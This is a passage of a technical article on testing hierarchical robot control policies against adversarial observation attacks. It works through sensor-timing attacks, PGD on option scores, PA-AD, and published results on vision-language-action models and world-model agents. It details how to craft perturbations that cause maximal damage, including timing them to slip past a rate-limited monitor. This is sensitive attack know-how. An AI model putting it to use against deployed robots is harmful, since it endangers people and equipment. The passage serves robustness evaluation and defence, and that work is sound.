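The low-level controller stops moving the robot when y = g − $e_L$. The remaining distance to that point halves at every step, so after 10 steps less than 0.1% of it is left. The robot comes to rest for good when the next decision leaves g unchanged. Substituting the first equation into the resting condition gives

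$$y = 0.5y + 0.5e_H - e_L \quad\Longrightarrow\quad y = e_H - 2e_L$$

With errors of 4 cm, the lasting offsets are as follows.

| Attack | $e_H$ | $e_L$ | Lasting offset, $e_H - 2e_L$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low level only | 0 | 4 | −8 cm |
| High level only | 4 | 0 | 4 cm |
| Same error to both | 4 | 4 | −4 cm |
| Opposite errors | 4 | −4 | 12 cm |

In the low-level attack, the robot settles 4 cm to one side of every target. The high-level controller reads the true offset but corrects only half of it at each interval. Starting from the centre, the robot is therefore at about −4, −6, −7 and −7.5 cm after the first four intervals, approaching −8 cm.

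When both levels receive the same constant error, the robot stops where the reading is zero, which is 4 cm from the true centre. The high-level error pushes it 4 cm one way and the low-level error pushes it 8 cm the other, so adding the high-level error halves the damage of the low-level attack.

The cancellation depends on the policy. If the high-level controller sent the robot to the opposite side of the centre, with g = −0.5 times the observed y, the same error at both levels would push the robot in the same direction through each. The same substitution gives y = −($e_H$ + 2$e_L$)/3. A 4 cm error would then cause an offset of about 2.7 cm through the low level alone, 1.3 cm through the high level alone and 4 cm through both.

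### How timing defeats the cancellation

The attacker at the shared sensor can do much better in the original corridor because the high-level controller uses only one reading in ten. The attacker adds 4 cm to that reading and subtracts 4 cm from the other nine.

Suppose the robot is at 12 cm when a decision is due. The sensor reports 16 cm, so the new target is 8 cm. The low-level controller receives the same reading and moves the robot by 0.5 × (8 − 16) = −4 cm, to 8 cm. From then on the readings are 4 cm too low, so the robot heads for 8 + 4 = 12 cm. After nine steps the remaining gap has shrunk from 4 cm to less than 0.01 cm, and the cycle repeats. The exact offset at each decision is 11.98 cm, almost the 12 cm that an attacker with separate access to each controller can achieve using opposite errors, even though this attack uses only a single sensor.

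The advantage shrinks if the high-level controller decides more often. If it decides every two steps, the same pattern produces about 6.7 cm. If it decides at every step, both levels always use the same readings, and the figure falls back to 4 cm.

A monitor might also notice the false reading jump by 8 cm twice in every interval. In the attack on the ANYmal walking robot, each error could change by at most a tenth of its maximum per step. Under that limit, going from +4 to −4 cm would take 20 steps, or two decision intervals, so this attack would be impossible.

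### Computing the attack when the subgoal stays in memory

An attacker who uses gradients can miss the 12 cm attack. At a decision step, the corridor robot's total sensitivity is −0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = −0.25, so a 1 cm rise in the reading immediately moves the robot 0.25 cm in the negative direction. But the target also rises by 0.5 cm, so by the end of the interval the robot is about 0.5 cm further in the positive direction.

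An attacker who looks one step ahead and wants to push the robot towards the positive side therefore chooses the wrong sign at every decision, which produces a constant error of −4 cm and an offset of only 4 cm.

The remedy is to measure the harm at the end of the interval, or sum it over the interval, and differentiate through the stored subgoal. This requires a differentiable simulator or a network that predicts the robot's next state, like the one in the HiSaRL attack. The test code must compute the subgoal once and keep it for the whole interval. If the code recomputes the subgoal from every false reading, it simulates a policy that picks a new subgoal at every step.

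Reusing training code can introduce another error. Vezhnevets and colleagues blocked gradients between the worker and the manager during training so that the manager's goals would keep their meaning as directions. An attacker has no reason to keep this restriction. If a tester leaves it in place, the gradient includes only the observation's direct effect on the worker's action, so the attack does not exploit the effect through the subgoal.

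### Getting past a discrete choice of option

When the high-level controller picks from a list of options, the indirect path usually has no gradient because a slight change in the observation doesn't alter the choice. PGD on the final action therefore disturbs the current option and changes the choice only by accident.

The option scores do have gradients. The attacker can pick a target option j and maximize its lead over the best alternative,

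$$m_j(\delta) = z_j(o + \delta) - \max_{i \ne j} z_i(o + \delta)$$

where $z_i$ is the score of option i. The controller chooses j as soon as $m_j$ is positive. With eight options, a full test needs seven PGD runs per decision, one for each wrong option.

On a shared sensor, the same false reading also affects how the low-level controller carries out the new option. An objective that covers both is

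$$\max_\delta \; H\big(\pi_L(o + \delta,\, j)\big) + \lambda \min\big(0,\, m_j(\delta)\big)$$

where H measures the harm done by the action, for example the critic's value with its sign reversed. The second term penalizes any reading that doesn't yet select option j. Once j is ahead, the penalty disappears and the rest of the search goes into making the action worse. A large λ makes changing the option the first priority.

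Another smooth surrogate replaces the single choice with a blend of all the options, weighted by their probabilities. This needs only one PGD run, but it can lead the attack towards behaviour that the real policy never shows. If one option steers left around a pillar and the other steers right, an equal blend drives straight into it. With any surrogate, the tester has to run the resulting perturbation on the real policy and count only the harm it does there.

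### Long episodes and searches without gradients

Even with a differentiable simulator, gradients over a whole episode are unreliable. They are products of one derivative per time step, so they can shrink to almost nothing or become very large. In the corridor, the direct effect of one false reading halves at every step and falls to about 0.1% of its initial size after ten steps. For a walking robot, each footfall adds a sudden change.

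Memory use is easier to deal with. Trinh and colleagues also attacked RD-VLA, a robot model that refines an internal representation 12 times before each action. To run PGD through all 12 rounds, they stored only some of the intermediate values and recomputed the others. At a budget of 8/255, the attack reduced the success rate from 89.2% to zero. However, the attack covered only the rounds within a single decision, a much shorter chain than an episode.

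The attacker can target a recurrent policy's memory instead of following the consequences to the end. *ARB4WM* includes an objective that pushes an agent's internal state as far as possible from its value under clean observations. Errors in the recurrent part of this state can persist after the attack stops. In tests on four agents with learned world models, attacks on the internal state could be as damaging as attacks aimed directly at the actions. The objective should also suit Director, whose two levels share a world model.

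A search without gradients avoids these problems by running whole episodes and comparing the results. It works best when a few numbers describe the attack. The corridor attack needs only two numbers, the error at decision steps and the error at all other steps. Trying −4, 0 and 4 cm for each takes nine episodes and finds the 12 cm attack. For larger problems, *Robustness to Adversarial Attacks in Learning-Enabled Controllers* (2020) uses Bayesian optimization to attack at various steps of an episode. Bayesian optimization fits a statistical model to the attacks tried so far and uses it to choose the next one.

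Changing every pixel of an image without gradients is much harder. Trinh and colleagues ran Square Attack, which makes random changes and keeps those that work, on OpenVLA-OFT with 100 queries. The model still succeeded 95.5% of the time, compared with 96.5% without an attack. Ten steps of PGD, which uses gradients, reduced its success to 18.2%. A tester who had run only the gradient-free search would have concluded that the model was robust.

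A learned adversary also avoids the gradient problems. The theory in *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* assumes a victim without memory, so the adversary must also see the current subgoal and the number of steps until the next decision, as in the low-level attack. In the corridor, the adversary uses that countdown to decide when to switch the sign of the error. Options of variable length have no countdown, but the tester can give the adversary the current option and its probability of ending.

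### PA-AD, an attacker with two levels of its own

An adversary that outputs a complete false observation has a lot to learn when the victim reads video frames, because it must choose a value for every pixel at every step. In *Who Is the Strongest Enemy?*, Sun, Zheng and colleagues (2021) present PA-AD, a method that divides this work between two parts. PA-AD is itself a small hierarchy, but the experiments attacked only single-level policies.

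The upper part, the director, learns by reinforcement learning how the victim should misbehave. The lower part, the actor, does no learning and uses the victim's gradients to find a false observation that causes this behaviour. One step of the attack runs as follows:

1. The director reads the true state and proposes a target. For a victim that always picks its top-rated action, the target is one of the available actions. For a victim that samples its actions, it is a direction in which to shift the action probabilities.
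2. The actor searches the permitted observations for one that moves the victim towards the target. For a single target action, it maximizes that action's lead over the best alternative, as in the attack on option scores above. For continuous actions, it minimizes the distance between the victim's action and the target.
3. The victim acts on the false observation, and the director receives the victim's reward with the sign reversed.

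An Atari game has at most 18 actions, so the director chooses from far fewer options than an adversary that designs images. Sun and colleagues used a single FGSM step for the actor.

Dividing the work in this way need not weaken the attack. If the director learns the best possible policy and the actor solves its problem exactly, PA-AD is provably the strongest attack within the budget, though in practice neither is perfect. The proof uses the fact that a false observation affects a single-level victim only by changing its action probabilities at that step. When these probabilities move along a straight line at one state, the victim's value changes in one direction only, so it is enough to try moving the probabilities along every line and push as far as the budget allows.

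PA-AD's advantage over an ordinary learned adversary was largest on images. In Pong, with a budget of 0.0002 on a pixel scale from 0 to 1, the ordinary adversary lowered a policy's score only from 21 to 20, while PA-AD lowered it to −21, the worst possible score. Both adversaries trained for the same number of steps, so the result is better evidence of how efficiently each learns than of what the ordinary adversary could eventually achieve.

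The results on simulated robots are mixed. *On the Tension Between Optimality and Adversarial Robustness in Policy Optimization* later ran both attacks on newly trained policies with the same budgets. The table gives average rewards, and a lower reward means a stronger attack.

| Task | Learned adversary, Sun and colleagues | PA-AD, Sun and colleagues | Learned adversary, *On the Tension* | PA-AD, *On the Tension* |
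|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 636 | 160 | 79 | 823 |
| Walker2d | 1,086 | 804 | 719 | 336 |
| HalfCheetah | −660 | −356 | −213 | −69 |
| Ant | −872 | −2,580 | −1,398 | −3,107 |

PA-AD was clearly stronger on Ant, whose state has 111 numbers, and weaker on HalfCheetah, whose state has 17. On Hopper, whose state has 11, each attack was stronger in one of the two studies. A tester should run both attacks and report the lower reward.

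RAT, the attack by Bai and colleagues that learns from human preferences, divides the work in a similar way. One policy learns what the attacker wants the victim to do, and an adversary learns to falsify observations so that the victim does it. Unlike PA-AD, RAT doesn't have to solve a new gradient problem at every step of an attack, because its adversary is a trained network.

PA-AD must be modified to attack a layered policy, because a false observation at a decision step also sets a subgoal that outlasts the current action. Two false observations may cause the same action but set different subgoals. A director that specifies only the action can't distinguish them, so the proof no longer applies. The director should specify both the subgoal and the action at decision steps, and only the action at other steps. Its input must also include the current subgoal and the countdown. If both levels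 share a sensor, the actor may not find a single reading that produces both the desired subgoal and the desired action, so it needs a rule for which to prioritize. No published experiment appears to have tested this version.

### Why total damage does not identify the weaker level

An attack on the whole policy measures its total exposure, which is the return or safety margin the policy can lose to an attacker with a given kind of access. This is the relevant figure for deciding whether to deploy the robot, provided that the attack is strong and the access realistic. But it combines the direct and indirect paths, and different combinations can produce the same number. In the corridor, a lasting offset of 4 cm could come from an error in the high level alone, or from the same error in both levels, in which case the offset shows only part of an 8 cm low-level effect.

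This matters when someone tries to repair the policy. Suppose an engineer observes the 4 cm offset under a constant sensor error and adds a filter that removes all of the error from the high-level controller's readings. The low-level controller still receives the error, and nothing cancels its effect any more, so the offset doubles to 8 cm. Against the attacker who switches signs, the same filter reduces the offset from 12 cm to 8 cm. To predict either result, the engineer would have needed to attack each level separately as well.

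## Comparing the three attacks to find where the weakness lies

An engineer can find out which controller to repair by comparing attacks on the high level, the low level and both together, provided that the runs differ only in where the false observation goes. If the attack on one level has a larger budget, more computing time or easier starting positions, the engineer may identify the wrong controller.

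### The runs to make

The tester makes six kinds of run on the same trained policy, from the same starting states and under the same budget rule:

1. a clean run, with no perturbation
2. random noise on the high-level input, on the low-level input and on both
3. an optimised attack on the high-level controller alone
4. an optimised attack on the low-level controller alone
5. an optimised attack on both levels through one shared perturbation
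6. an optimised attack on both levels with a separate perturbation for each

Comparing the attack with random noise shows how much of the damage depends on the perturbation's direction and how much on its size alone, provided the noise is as large as the attack. FGSM moves every feature by the full ε, whereas noise drawn uniformly between −ε and ε has only about 58% of that size in the L2 norm. Adding +ε or −ε to each feature at random makes the two sizes equal.

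Testing each attack at three or four budgets, from one that barely lowers the success rate to one that nearly eliminates it, should cover the range in which the levels differ. A single budget is not enough, because if it is too small, no attack has any effect, and if it is too large, every attack succeeds and both levels look equally weak.

At each budget, the tester should try several attack methods on each level and keep the most damaging result. The benchmark *ARB4WM* tested five attack objectives on 80 combinations of agent and task, and no objective was the strongest in more than 32 of them. *WMAttack* (2026) automates such a search against agents with learned world models by varying the attack type and settings.

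Keeping the best of many attempts also tends to overstate the damage. Suppose ten attacks all leave the policy with a true success rate of 50%, and the tester runs each for 100 episodes. The lowest of the ten measured rates will be about 42% on average, by chance alone. The tester can avoid this bias by choosing the attack on one set of episodes and measuring its damage on a fresh set.

### What to record

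The return can't distinguish a wrong target from poor execution, so the tester also needs measurements from inside the policy. At every decision, the test program computes the subgoal from the false observation and from the true one, and logs the distance between them:

$$D_g = \|\pi_H(\tilde o_H) - \pi_H(o_H)\|$$

Subgoal displacement is the distance between the subgoals the controller chooses from the clean observation and from the attacked one. Both observations must come from the same moment of the same run. A subgoal from a separate clean run can't serve as the reference, because the attacked robot is soon somewhere else and ought to have different subgoals. If the controller picks from a set of options, the equivalent measure is the share of decisions at which the two observations lead to different options. A controller that samples its options should use the same random draw for both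 observations, or some of the differences will be due to chance.

The tracking error is the distance between the robot's position at the end of the interval and the subgoal that the low-level controller received. Suppose the correct subgoal is x = 6, the attack moves it to x = 9, and the robot arrives at x = 8.8. The displacement is 3 and the tracking error is 0.2, which suggests that the weakness is in the high-level controller. If the subgoal had stayed at 6 and the robot had stopped at 3, the displacement would be zero and the tracking error would be 3, which suggests that the weakness is in the low-level controller.

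The log should also include safety violations and the change in each action, for each joint and step. *BadWAM* (2026) attacked robot models that predict the future along with their actions, and cut one model's success rate from 96.5% to 43.1%. The attack changed some parts of the action, and some steps of the planned sequence, much more than others, so an average could hide a large error in the one that matters, such as the gripper.

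### Tracing a failure to one level

Attacks on each level alone measure what could go wrong there. To find out what did go wrong in an attack on the whole policy, the tester can split that attack up:

1. Optimise a shared perturbation against the whole policy, and record the damage.
2. Repeat the run, giving the false observation to the high-level controller and the true one to the low-level controller.
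3. Repeat it again the other way round.

The attack that switched the sign of a 4 cm error pushed the centring robot about 12 cm off centre. The offset is 4 cm if only the high-level controller receives the false readings and about 8 cm if only the low-level controller does, so about two thirds of the damage comes through the low level.

Replaying the recorded perturbations exactly can make a vulnerable level look robust. Once the robot leaves the path it took under the full attack, a perturbation computed for the old position may do nothing at the new one. A better method is to recompute the perturbation at every step with the original objective, still aimed at the whole policy, and deliver it to only one level.

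Another version of the test takes less work because it doesn't move the robot. At each state of the attacked run, the test program compares the actions computed from all four combinations of true and false input to the two levels. Between the high level's decisions, the program must use the subgoals stored at the last decision, one computed from true input and one from false input. This shows which level changed the action, but not whether the change mattered later.

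The split between levels explains one attack but doesn't show that the other level is safe. An attacker will use whichever level is easier to exploit, and if the engineer hardens that one, the next attack may go through the other. Attacking each level alone reveals this second weakness.

### When the damage does not add up

Let $D_H$, $D_L$ and $D_{HL}$ be the drops in success when the false observation goes to the high level, the low level and both. The interaction is the joint drop minus the two single drops:

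$$I = D_{HL} - D_H - D_L$$

Suppose success falls from 90% to 70% when the attack reaches only the high level, to 60% when it reaches only the low level, and to 20% when it reaches both. The drops are 20, 30 and 70 points. If the two separate drops had added up, success under the joint attack would have been 40%, so the interaction is 20 points.

The interaction between the two attacks depends on the scale used to measure it. In the centring example, the separate offsets of 4 cm and 8 cm add up to the joint offset of 12 cm, so there is no interaction in centimetres. But if the robot fails whenever it is more than 10 cm off centre, neither attack causes any failures alone, while the joint attack always causes failure. The interaction in the success rate is then 100 percentage points, even though each error had the same effect as it had alone. An interaction in the success rate therefore doesn't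 show that the two controllers amplify each other's mistakes, and the tester should also compute the interaction on a continuous measure such as distance.

Success rates also cannot fall below zero. If the single attacks lower a 90% success rate by 60 and 70 points, the joint attack can lower it by at most 90, so the interaction must be −40 points or lower regardless of how the controllers behave. Using attack budgets at which each single attack leaves most episodes successful avoids this problem.

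The formula isolates how the levels combine only if all three runs use perturbations from the same attack, as in the split above. If the attacks are optimised separately, part of the interaction may come from the joint attacker's ability to coordinate the two errors. The formula then measures a different quantity, though one that is still useful for a security assessment.

### How many episodes, and how many trained policies

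A hundred episodes per condition sounds like plenty, yet it cannot separate a success rate of 45% from one of 55%. The standard error of the difference is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.45 \times 0.55}{100} + \frac{0.55 \times 0.45}{100}} \approx 0.07$$

or 7 points, which gives a 95% confidence interval from about −4 to 24 points. Zero lies inside it. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of this size, the tester needs about 390 episodes per condition.

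The interaction is harder to estimate because it combines four measured rates. With the example rates of 90%, 70%, 60% and 20%, running 100 episodes for each rate would give an interaction of 20 points, plus or minus about 16. Running 400 episodes per rate would halve that margin.

Starting every condition from the same states helps if some starts are hard under all conditions, because those episodes cancel out of the difference, but the gain can be small. When Bhosikar and colleagues altered LeWorldModel's goal image, they paired 300 attacked episodes with clean runs of the same episodes. The drop was 54.7 points, with a 95% confidence interval from 48.7 to 60.7. Treating the two sets as independent would have widened the margin only from 6.0 points to about 6.5.

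Running more test episodes cannot make up for having trained only one policy. In *HIQL*, Park, Ghosh and colleagues (2023) trained a two-level navigation policy from eight random seeds. On one set of training data for their largest maze, the resulting policies succeeded 52.9% of the time on average, with a standard deviation of 17.4 percentage points between seeds. The success rates of two policies trained with identical code can therefore differ by more than many attacks would reduce either one.

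Someone deploying one particular policy needs only that policy's results. To support a claim about a design, the tester should compare the levels within each of several trained policies. If both levels were equally weak, the same level would still come out worse in all five policies by chance one time in 16, and in all six policies one time in 32.

The comparison takes 8,400 perturbed episodes (five policies × 80 episodes × three budgets × the seven perturbed conditions in the list) plus 400 clean ones. The search for strong attacks is extra and will probably take more compute than the comparison itself.

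### Reading the pattern of results

The table gives the likeliest cause for each common pattern and a check that can confirm it.

| Result | Likely cause | Next check |
|---|---|---|
| High-level attack lowers success; subgoals move, tracking error stays low | The high-level controller picks wrong targets | Hand the low level those subgoals with no attack running |
| High-level attack lowers success; tracking error rises | The subgoals lie outside what the low level has practised | Keep subgoals within the training range and rerun |
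| Low-level attack lowers success; subgoals hardly move | The low-level controller is oversensitive | Measure its execution margin |
| Subgoals move a long way; the return stays the same | The low level ignores its subgoal, or the task doesn't depend on it | Change the subgoal directly |
| Each level withstands its own attack; the joint attack succeeds | The errors add up past a failure threshold, or the levels amplify each other | Compute the interaction on a continuous measure |
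| A shared perturbation does less harm than an attack on one level | The two paths partly cancel | Give each level a separate perturbation |
| Separate perturbations on both levels do less harm than an attack on one | The search failed, because this attacker could have copied the single-level attack | Start the search from the single-level attack |
| Random noise does as much harm as the optimised attack | The attack is faulty, or the policy breaks under any disturbance | Lower the budget |
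| White-box attack fails; a gradient-free or transferred attack succeeds | Masked gradients | Attack without the victim's gradients, or through a smooth surrogate |
| The return rises under attack | The clean policy is poor, or the attack makes it break a safety limit | Inspect clean performance and the safety log |

Masked gradients are a particular concern in a layered policy. A policy has masked gradients when harmful perturbations exist but its gradient doesn't help an attacker find them. Rounding an input or making a hard choice between options can cause this. A high-level controller that rounds the robot's position to a map cell could resist every gradient attack and still send the robot the wrong way when a small shift crosses a cell boundary. Other warning signs are gradients close to zero, a single FGSM step that does more damage than PGD, and damage that doesn't grow with the perturbation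 budget.

One way to check is to attack without the victim's gradients. *Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems* (2026) does this using only recordings of the task done safely, which need not come from the victim. The attacker trains a substitute policy and a model of the safety constraints on these recordings, then uses both models to search for perturbations. Gradient masking in the victim can't disrupt that search. A failed attack would prove little, however, because the perturbations may not transfer to the victim.

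### Three robot models attacked stage by stage

In the closest published comparison of this kind, Trinh and colleagues (July 2026) attacked three robot models at separate stages. OpenVLA-OFT (about 7 billion parameters) maps an image and instruction directly to an action, DeepThinkVLA (about 3 billion) writes a plan first, and RD-VLA (0.5 billion) runs 12 rounds of internal refinement. All three are staged models rather than learned hierarchies, because none has a high-level controller whose subgoal persists for an interval.

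The researchers added noise or gradient perturbations to the camera image and random noise to the finished action. In DeepThinkVLA, they also tampered with the written plan. Each condition covered 40 simulated tasks and 600 episodes. The table gives success rates as percentages.

| Perturbation | OpenVLA-OFT | DeepThinkVLA | RD-VLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.5 | 93.0 | 89.2 |
| Gaussian noise on the image, standard deviation 0.05 | 90.2 | 93.3 | 73.8 |
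| Gaussian noise on the image, standard deviation 0.2 | 89.0 | 92.7 | 14.8 |
| FGSM on the image, 8/255 | 83.5 | 55.8 | 65.2 (transferred) |
| PGD on the image, 8/255 | 18.2 | 49.8 | 0.0 |
| Gaussian noise on the action, standard deviation 0.1 | 80.5 | 86.7 | 76.2 |
| Gaussian noise on the action, standard deviation 0.5 | 0.0 | 8.0 | 8.7 |

The models' robustness ranking depends on the attack. OpenVLA-OFT looks much more robust than DeepThinkVLA under FGSM but is much weaker under PGD, so a study that used only FGSM would have ranked them wrongly. The FGSM figure for RD-VLA is not comparable with the other two, because the researchers computed the perturbations on DeepThinkVLA and transferred them to RD-VLA.

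The Gaussian noise and the PGD attack also differ in size. A PGD budget of 8/255 is about 0.03 on a pixel scale from 0 to 1, so noise with a standard deviation of 0.2 is more than six times as large. At a standard deviation of 0.05, which is closer to the PGD budget, RD-VLA still succeeded in 73.8% of episodes, compared with none under PGD. RD-VLA tolerates ordinary noise poorly, but deliberate attacks reduce its performance far more.

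All three models failed abruptly when the standard deviation of the action noise was somewhere between 0.1 and 0.5. This noise enters after all the learned processing, so the similar results suggest that the final step from action to movement does not explain why RD-VLA is so much weaker under image noise. They do not show whether the action stage is more fragile than the image stage, because a standard deviation of 0.1 in an action cannot be compared directly with one of 0.1 in a pixel. Testers face the same problem when they compare perturbations of an observation with perturbations of a subgoal.

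The gap between FGSM and PGD on OpenVLA-OFT suggested that the model's gradients might be masked. To test this, the researchers repeated PGD with gradients averaged over two slightly shifted and brightened copies of each image, which can recover a useful direction when a single gradient is unreliable. This lowered success by an average of only 1.7 points more than ordinary PGD. They concluded that masking was not the cause and attributed the gap to curvature, which FGSM's single large step follows badly. They acknowledge that two copies is few, since 8 to 16 is usual. But PGD worked on this model, so the model's gradients contained useful information.

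### Whether errors grow with each round of reasoning

RD-VLA applies the same function repeatedly, so an error in its input might grow with each round. Trinh and colleagues tested this by running the model with 4, 8 and 12 rounds. If compounding at a fixed rate explained the model's sensitivity to Gaussian noise, each round would have to multiply the error by about 1.19, and going from 8 rounds to 12 would double the error in the action. But under PGD at 8/255, the ratio of action error to pixel budget barely changed, from 48.70 with 8 rounds to 48.96 with 12. The model failed every attacked episode at all three settings.

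The researchers conclude that the fragility lies in the image encoder or in the state on which the rounds settle, and does not build up round by round. Their data make this less certain. With 12 rounds, halving the budget to 4/255 lowered the average action error only from 1.536 to 1.510. The error had apparently reached a ceiling, which could have hidden growth over further rounds. The predicted factor also came from Gaussian noise, while the test used PGD. The experiment needs repeating at a budget small enough that the action error still rises with the budget. A tester who varies a hierarchy's decision interval to see whether errors build up should choose the budget in the same way.

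### What else differed between the models

The reasoning method may not have caused these differences, because there was only one model of each kind, and the three also differ in size, image encoder, action output and training data. The encoder family is an unlikely explanation, since RD-VLA and OpenVLA-OFT share one, yet Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.2 lowered their scores by 74.3 and 7.5 points, respectively. Size is harder to rule out. The researchers point out that the 3-billion-parameter model withstood the noise at least as well as the 7-billion-parameter one, but RD-VLA is by far the smallest of the three, so its size could still contribute to its weakness.

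One control avoids these problems by comparing a single model with and without its written plan. Under the strongest Gaussian noise, DeepThinkVLA succeeded in 91.2% of episodes with the plan left empty and 92.7% with the plan. The researchers could not detect a real difference, and a further test indicated that any effect was within 5 percentage points in either direction. The plan therefore contributed little or nothing to the model's resistance to noise. The control has a weakness, because nothing in the model's training resembled an empty plan, but it is still better evidence about reasoning than a comparison of three unrelated models.

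The tests also covered seven kinds of ordinary change, such as a moved camera or different lighting. RD-VLA lost far more than the other two in most of them. When the robot started in an unusual position, all three did badly, and the gap between RD-VLA and OpenVLA-OFT shrank to 9.6 points. The ranking depends on the kind of disturbance as well as its strength.

### Aiming at a component does not locate the fault

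*ARB4WM* instead perturbs only the camera image and varies what the attacker tries to disturb inside the agent. It tests four agents of the Dreamer family, which learn a world model and choose actions based on its internal state. None has a high-level controller.

The table gives results for R2-Dreamer, the most robust of the four agents, on ten robot-arm tasks (MetaWorld) and ten simulated control tasks (DMC). The score is the average performance over a range of budgets, where 1 means full performance at every budget. The last column covers all four agents and counts the agent-task pairs in which each objective did the most damage.

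| What the attack tries to do | MetaWorld | DMC | Strongest in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (random noise) | 0.873 | 0.819 | not counted |
| Change the distribution of actions | 0.587 | 0.351 | 12 of 80 |
| Make the choice of action more random | 0.468 | 0.381 | 28 of 80 |
| Lower the predicted value of the state | 0.497 | 0.350 | 32 of 80 |
| Shift the internal state | 0.597 | 0.391 | 4 of 80 |
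| Make the internal state disagree with the model's prediction | 0.651 | 0.421 | 4 of 80 |

The optimised attacks all did much more damage than noise, and there is a strong case for trying several objectives. The agent's action comes from its policy network, and these attacks took place after training, when the value estimate no longer shapes the policy. A false image that lowers the predicted value must therefore do its harm by changing the internal state that the policy also reads, so these results don't show that the value estimate is the weakest component. To find the component at fault, a tester has to give the false internal state to one component and the true one to the others, as in the split between levels.

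The same benchmark compared the timing of attacks on four of the DMC tasks. R2-Dreamer's average score, which here includes the runs with random noise, was 0.581 when the attack covered every frame. It was 0.749 when the attack covered only the first half of the episode and 0.808 when it covered only the second, although the halves have equal numbers of frames. An early error has longer to do harm and can stay in the agent's memory. Attacking every second frame gave a score of 0.771, and attacking every fourth frame gave 0.937.

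The last figure comes from agents that read every frame, so they can use the three true frames in every four to correct their internal state. A high-level controller that reads only one frame in ten gets no such correction if the attacker falsifies that frame, so sparse attacks may still harm it.

### What an existing library can automate

*RoAd-RL* supplies much of the routine code for such tests. A tester chooses trained policies, attacks, optional defences and performance measures, and the library runs every combination over several budgets and seeds. It includes FGSM, PGD and a method that changes only the few most influential features, and seven defences that filter the observation. It reports the mean and median return, the average of the worst episodes, safety violations and the area under the curve of return against budget.

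Its own benchmark covers 192 combinations and 115,200 episodes on a moon-landing task and a motorway-driving task, all with single-level policies. One result shows why clean performance should be considered first. On the landing task, a policy trained with PPO did 28% to 47% better under attack than without it. The policy was poor, with a best average reward of 122.5 compared with 273.4 and 286.0 for the other two, and the researchers attribute the gain to perturbations that happened to act as helpful noise. On the driving task, another PPO policy scored exactly 1.000 under every attack and every defence. This could mean perfect robustness, but a policy that ignores its observations would also score 1.000.

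The library's filters can lower a policy's score more than the attacks do. Averaging the last three observations raised one policy's score on the landing task from 0.590 to 0.752 under PGD, while clipping unusual readings lowered it to −0.846. A tester should therefore also run any filter without an attack.

The library has no built-in support for hierarchies. It requires a policy that maps one observation to one action, so a tester has to wrap each controller as a separate policy, with the subgoal as the high-level controller's action. For the low-level controller, the wrapper must hold the current subgoal fixed while the attack searches. The attack receives the step number, so the tester can restrict the high-level attack to decision steps.

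Two of the library's default settings could distort the result. It measures the perturbation limit in the L∞ norm for policies with discrete actions and in the L2 norm for policies with continuous actions. In a hierarchy with discrete options above and continuous motor commands below, the same ε would then allow very different perturbations at the two levels. Its PGD also takes ten steps, each a tenth of the budget, so it can reach the limit only if every step goes in the same direction. This may be why FGSM did more damage than PGD to one of the landing policies. Larger steps and several random starts would make the attack stronger. The tester also has to add the learned adversary and the gradient-free attacks, which the library doesn't yet include.

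### Whether hierarchy itself gives robustness

After comparing the levels, a designer may want to know whether using a hierarchy helps at all. Park and colleagues give the best-developed argument that it does, although their argument concerns errors in a learned value function rather than false observations.

HIQL uses recorded data to learn a value function, which estimates how close each state is to each goal, and derives both controllers from it. The high-level controller proposes a subgoal k steps ahead, and the low-level controller chooses actions that lead towards it. The analysis uses an agent that can step left or right along a line, with its goal T steps away. The true value of a state is minus its distance from the goal, and the learned value is the true value plus random noise proportional to that distance, with strength σ.

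A single-level policy compares the values of the two neighbouring positions. The true values differ by only 2, while the noise grows with T, so for a distant goal the noise often decides. The probability of a wrong step is

$$q(T) = \Phi\left(\frac{-\sqrt{2}}{\sigma\sqrt{1+T^2}}\right)$$

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. The high-level controller compares positions k steps away on either side, whose true values differ by 2k. The low-level controller compares neighbouring positions, but for a subgoal only k steps away, where there is less noise. The probability of a wrong step is then at most

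$$q(T/k) + q(k)$$

where the first term is the high-level controller's chance of error and the second is the low-level controller's.

With T = 50 and σ = 0.1, the single-level policy goes the wrong way 39% of the time, while the two-level policy with k = 7 does so at most 4.8% of the time. With k = 1, the upper bound for the two-level policy is also 39%. With ten times as much noise, the single-level policy goes the wrong way 49% of the time and the bound for k = 7 rises to 84%, so the two-level policy is no longer guaranteed to do better.

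An experiment in computer-generated mazes supports the argument. For distant goals in new mazes, HIQL chose the correct action 59.9% of the time, compared with 47.5% for a single-level policy and 47.2% for a two-level method whose subgoals lie only one step ahead. The standard deviations for HIQL and the single-level policy were about 10 and 9 points, so the exact gap is uncertain, but the benefit seems to come from setting subgoals further ahead rather than from having two controllers.

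This does not make a hierarchy robust to false observations. The analysis assumes that the noise is independent from one pair of states to the next, which the researchers list as a limitation, but an attacker chooses coordinated errors. Both controllers also make a new choice at every step in the analysis, so a wrong subgoal never lasts for an interval. Most importantly, the noise affects what the controllers learn, whereas an attacker falsifies their observations after training, when HIQL no longer uses its value function.

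On the same line, little of the advantage carries over when an attacker shifts the observed position by up to ε. Suppose both policies have learned to step in the correct direction everywhere. The single-level policy goes wrong only within ε of the goal, where the false position can lie on the far side of it. If both levels of the hierarchy read the same false position, the hierarchy goes wrong in the same places. If the attacker can give each level a different position, the hierarchy can also fail far from the goal, because the low-level controller turns back when its observed position is past the subgoal. This is possible whenever 2ε is larger than k.

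Other theoretical results also favour hierarchy. *Online Robust Policy Learning in the Presence of Unknown Adversaries* (2018) derives a better lower bound on the return, under certain conditions, for a hierarchy that switches between policies. That benefit comes from adding a response to attacks, which an ordinary hierarchy lacks.

Results from experiments without an attacker are mixed. Cristea-Platon and colleagues compared Director with DreamerV3, a single-level agent with a similar world model. After training in a small square room, Director reached the target in 60% of attempts in an S-shaped maze, while DreamerV3 never reached it. But they note that Director did worse than an earlier single-level Dreamer agent on many individual tasks. The comparison was also imperfect because DreamerV3 repeated each action twice and Director did not. Director kept its advantage on new walking speeds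 at every decision interval they tried. A hierarchy with a very short interval should behave almost like a single-level policy, so some of the advantage may come from other differences between the agents, such as the action repetition.

How a hierarchy is built can matter as much as having one. In a trial with a physical robot, *What Matters in Orchestrating Robot Policies* (2026) found that a single-level model placed 3 of 15 fruits correctly, a simple hierarchy 9 and a carefully built one 12. The carefully built version added a memory, a planner that reasons before answering and a check for success. If we compared only that version with the single-level model, we would attribute the effect of these additions to the hierarchy itself.

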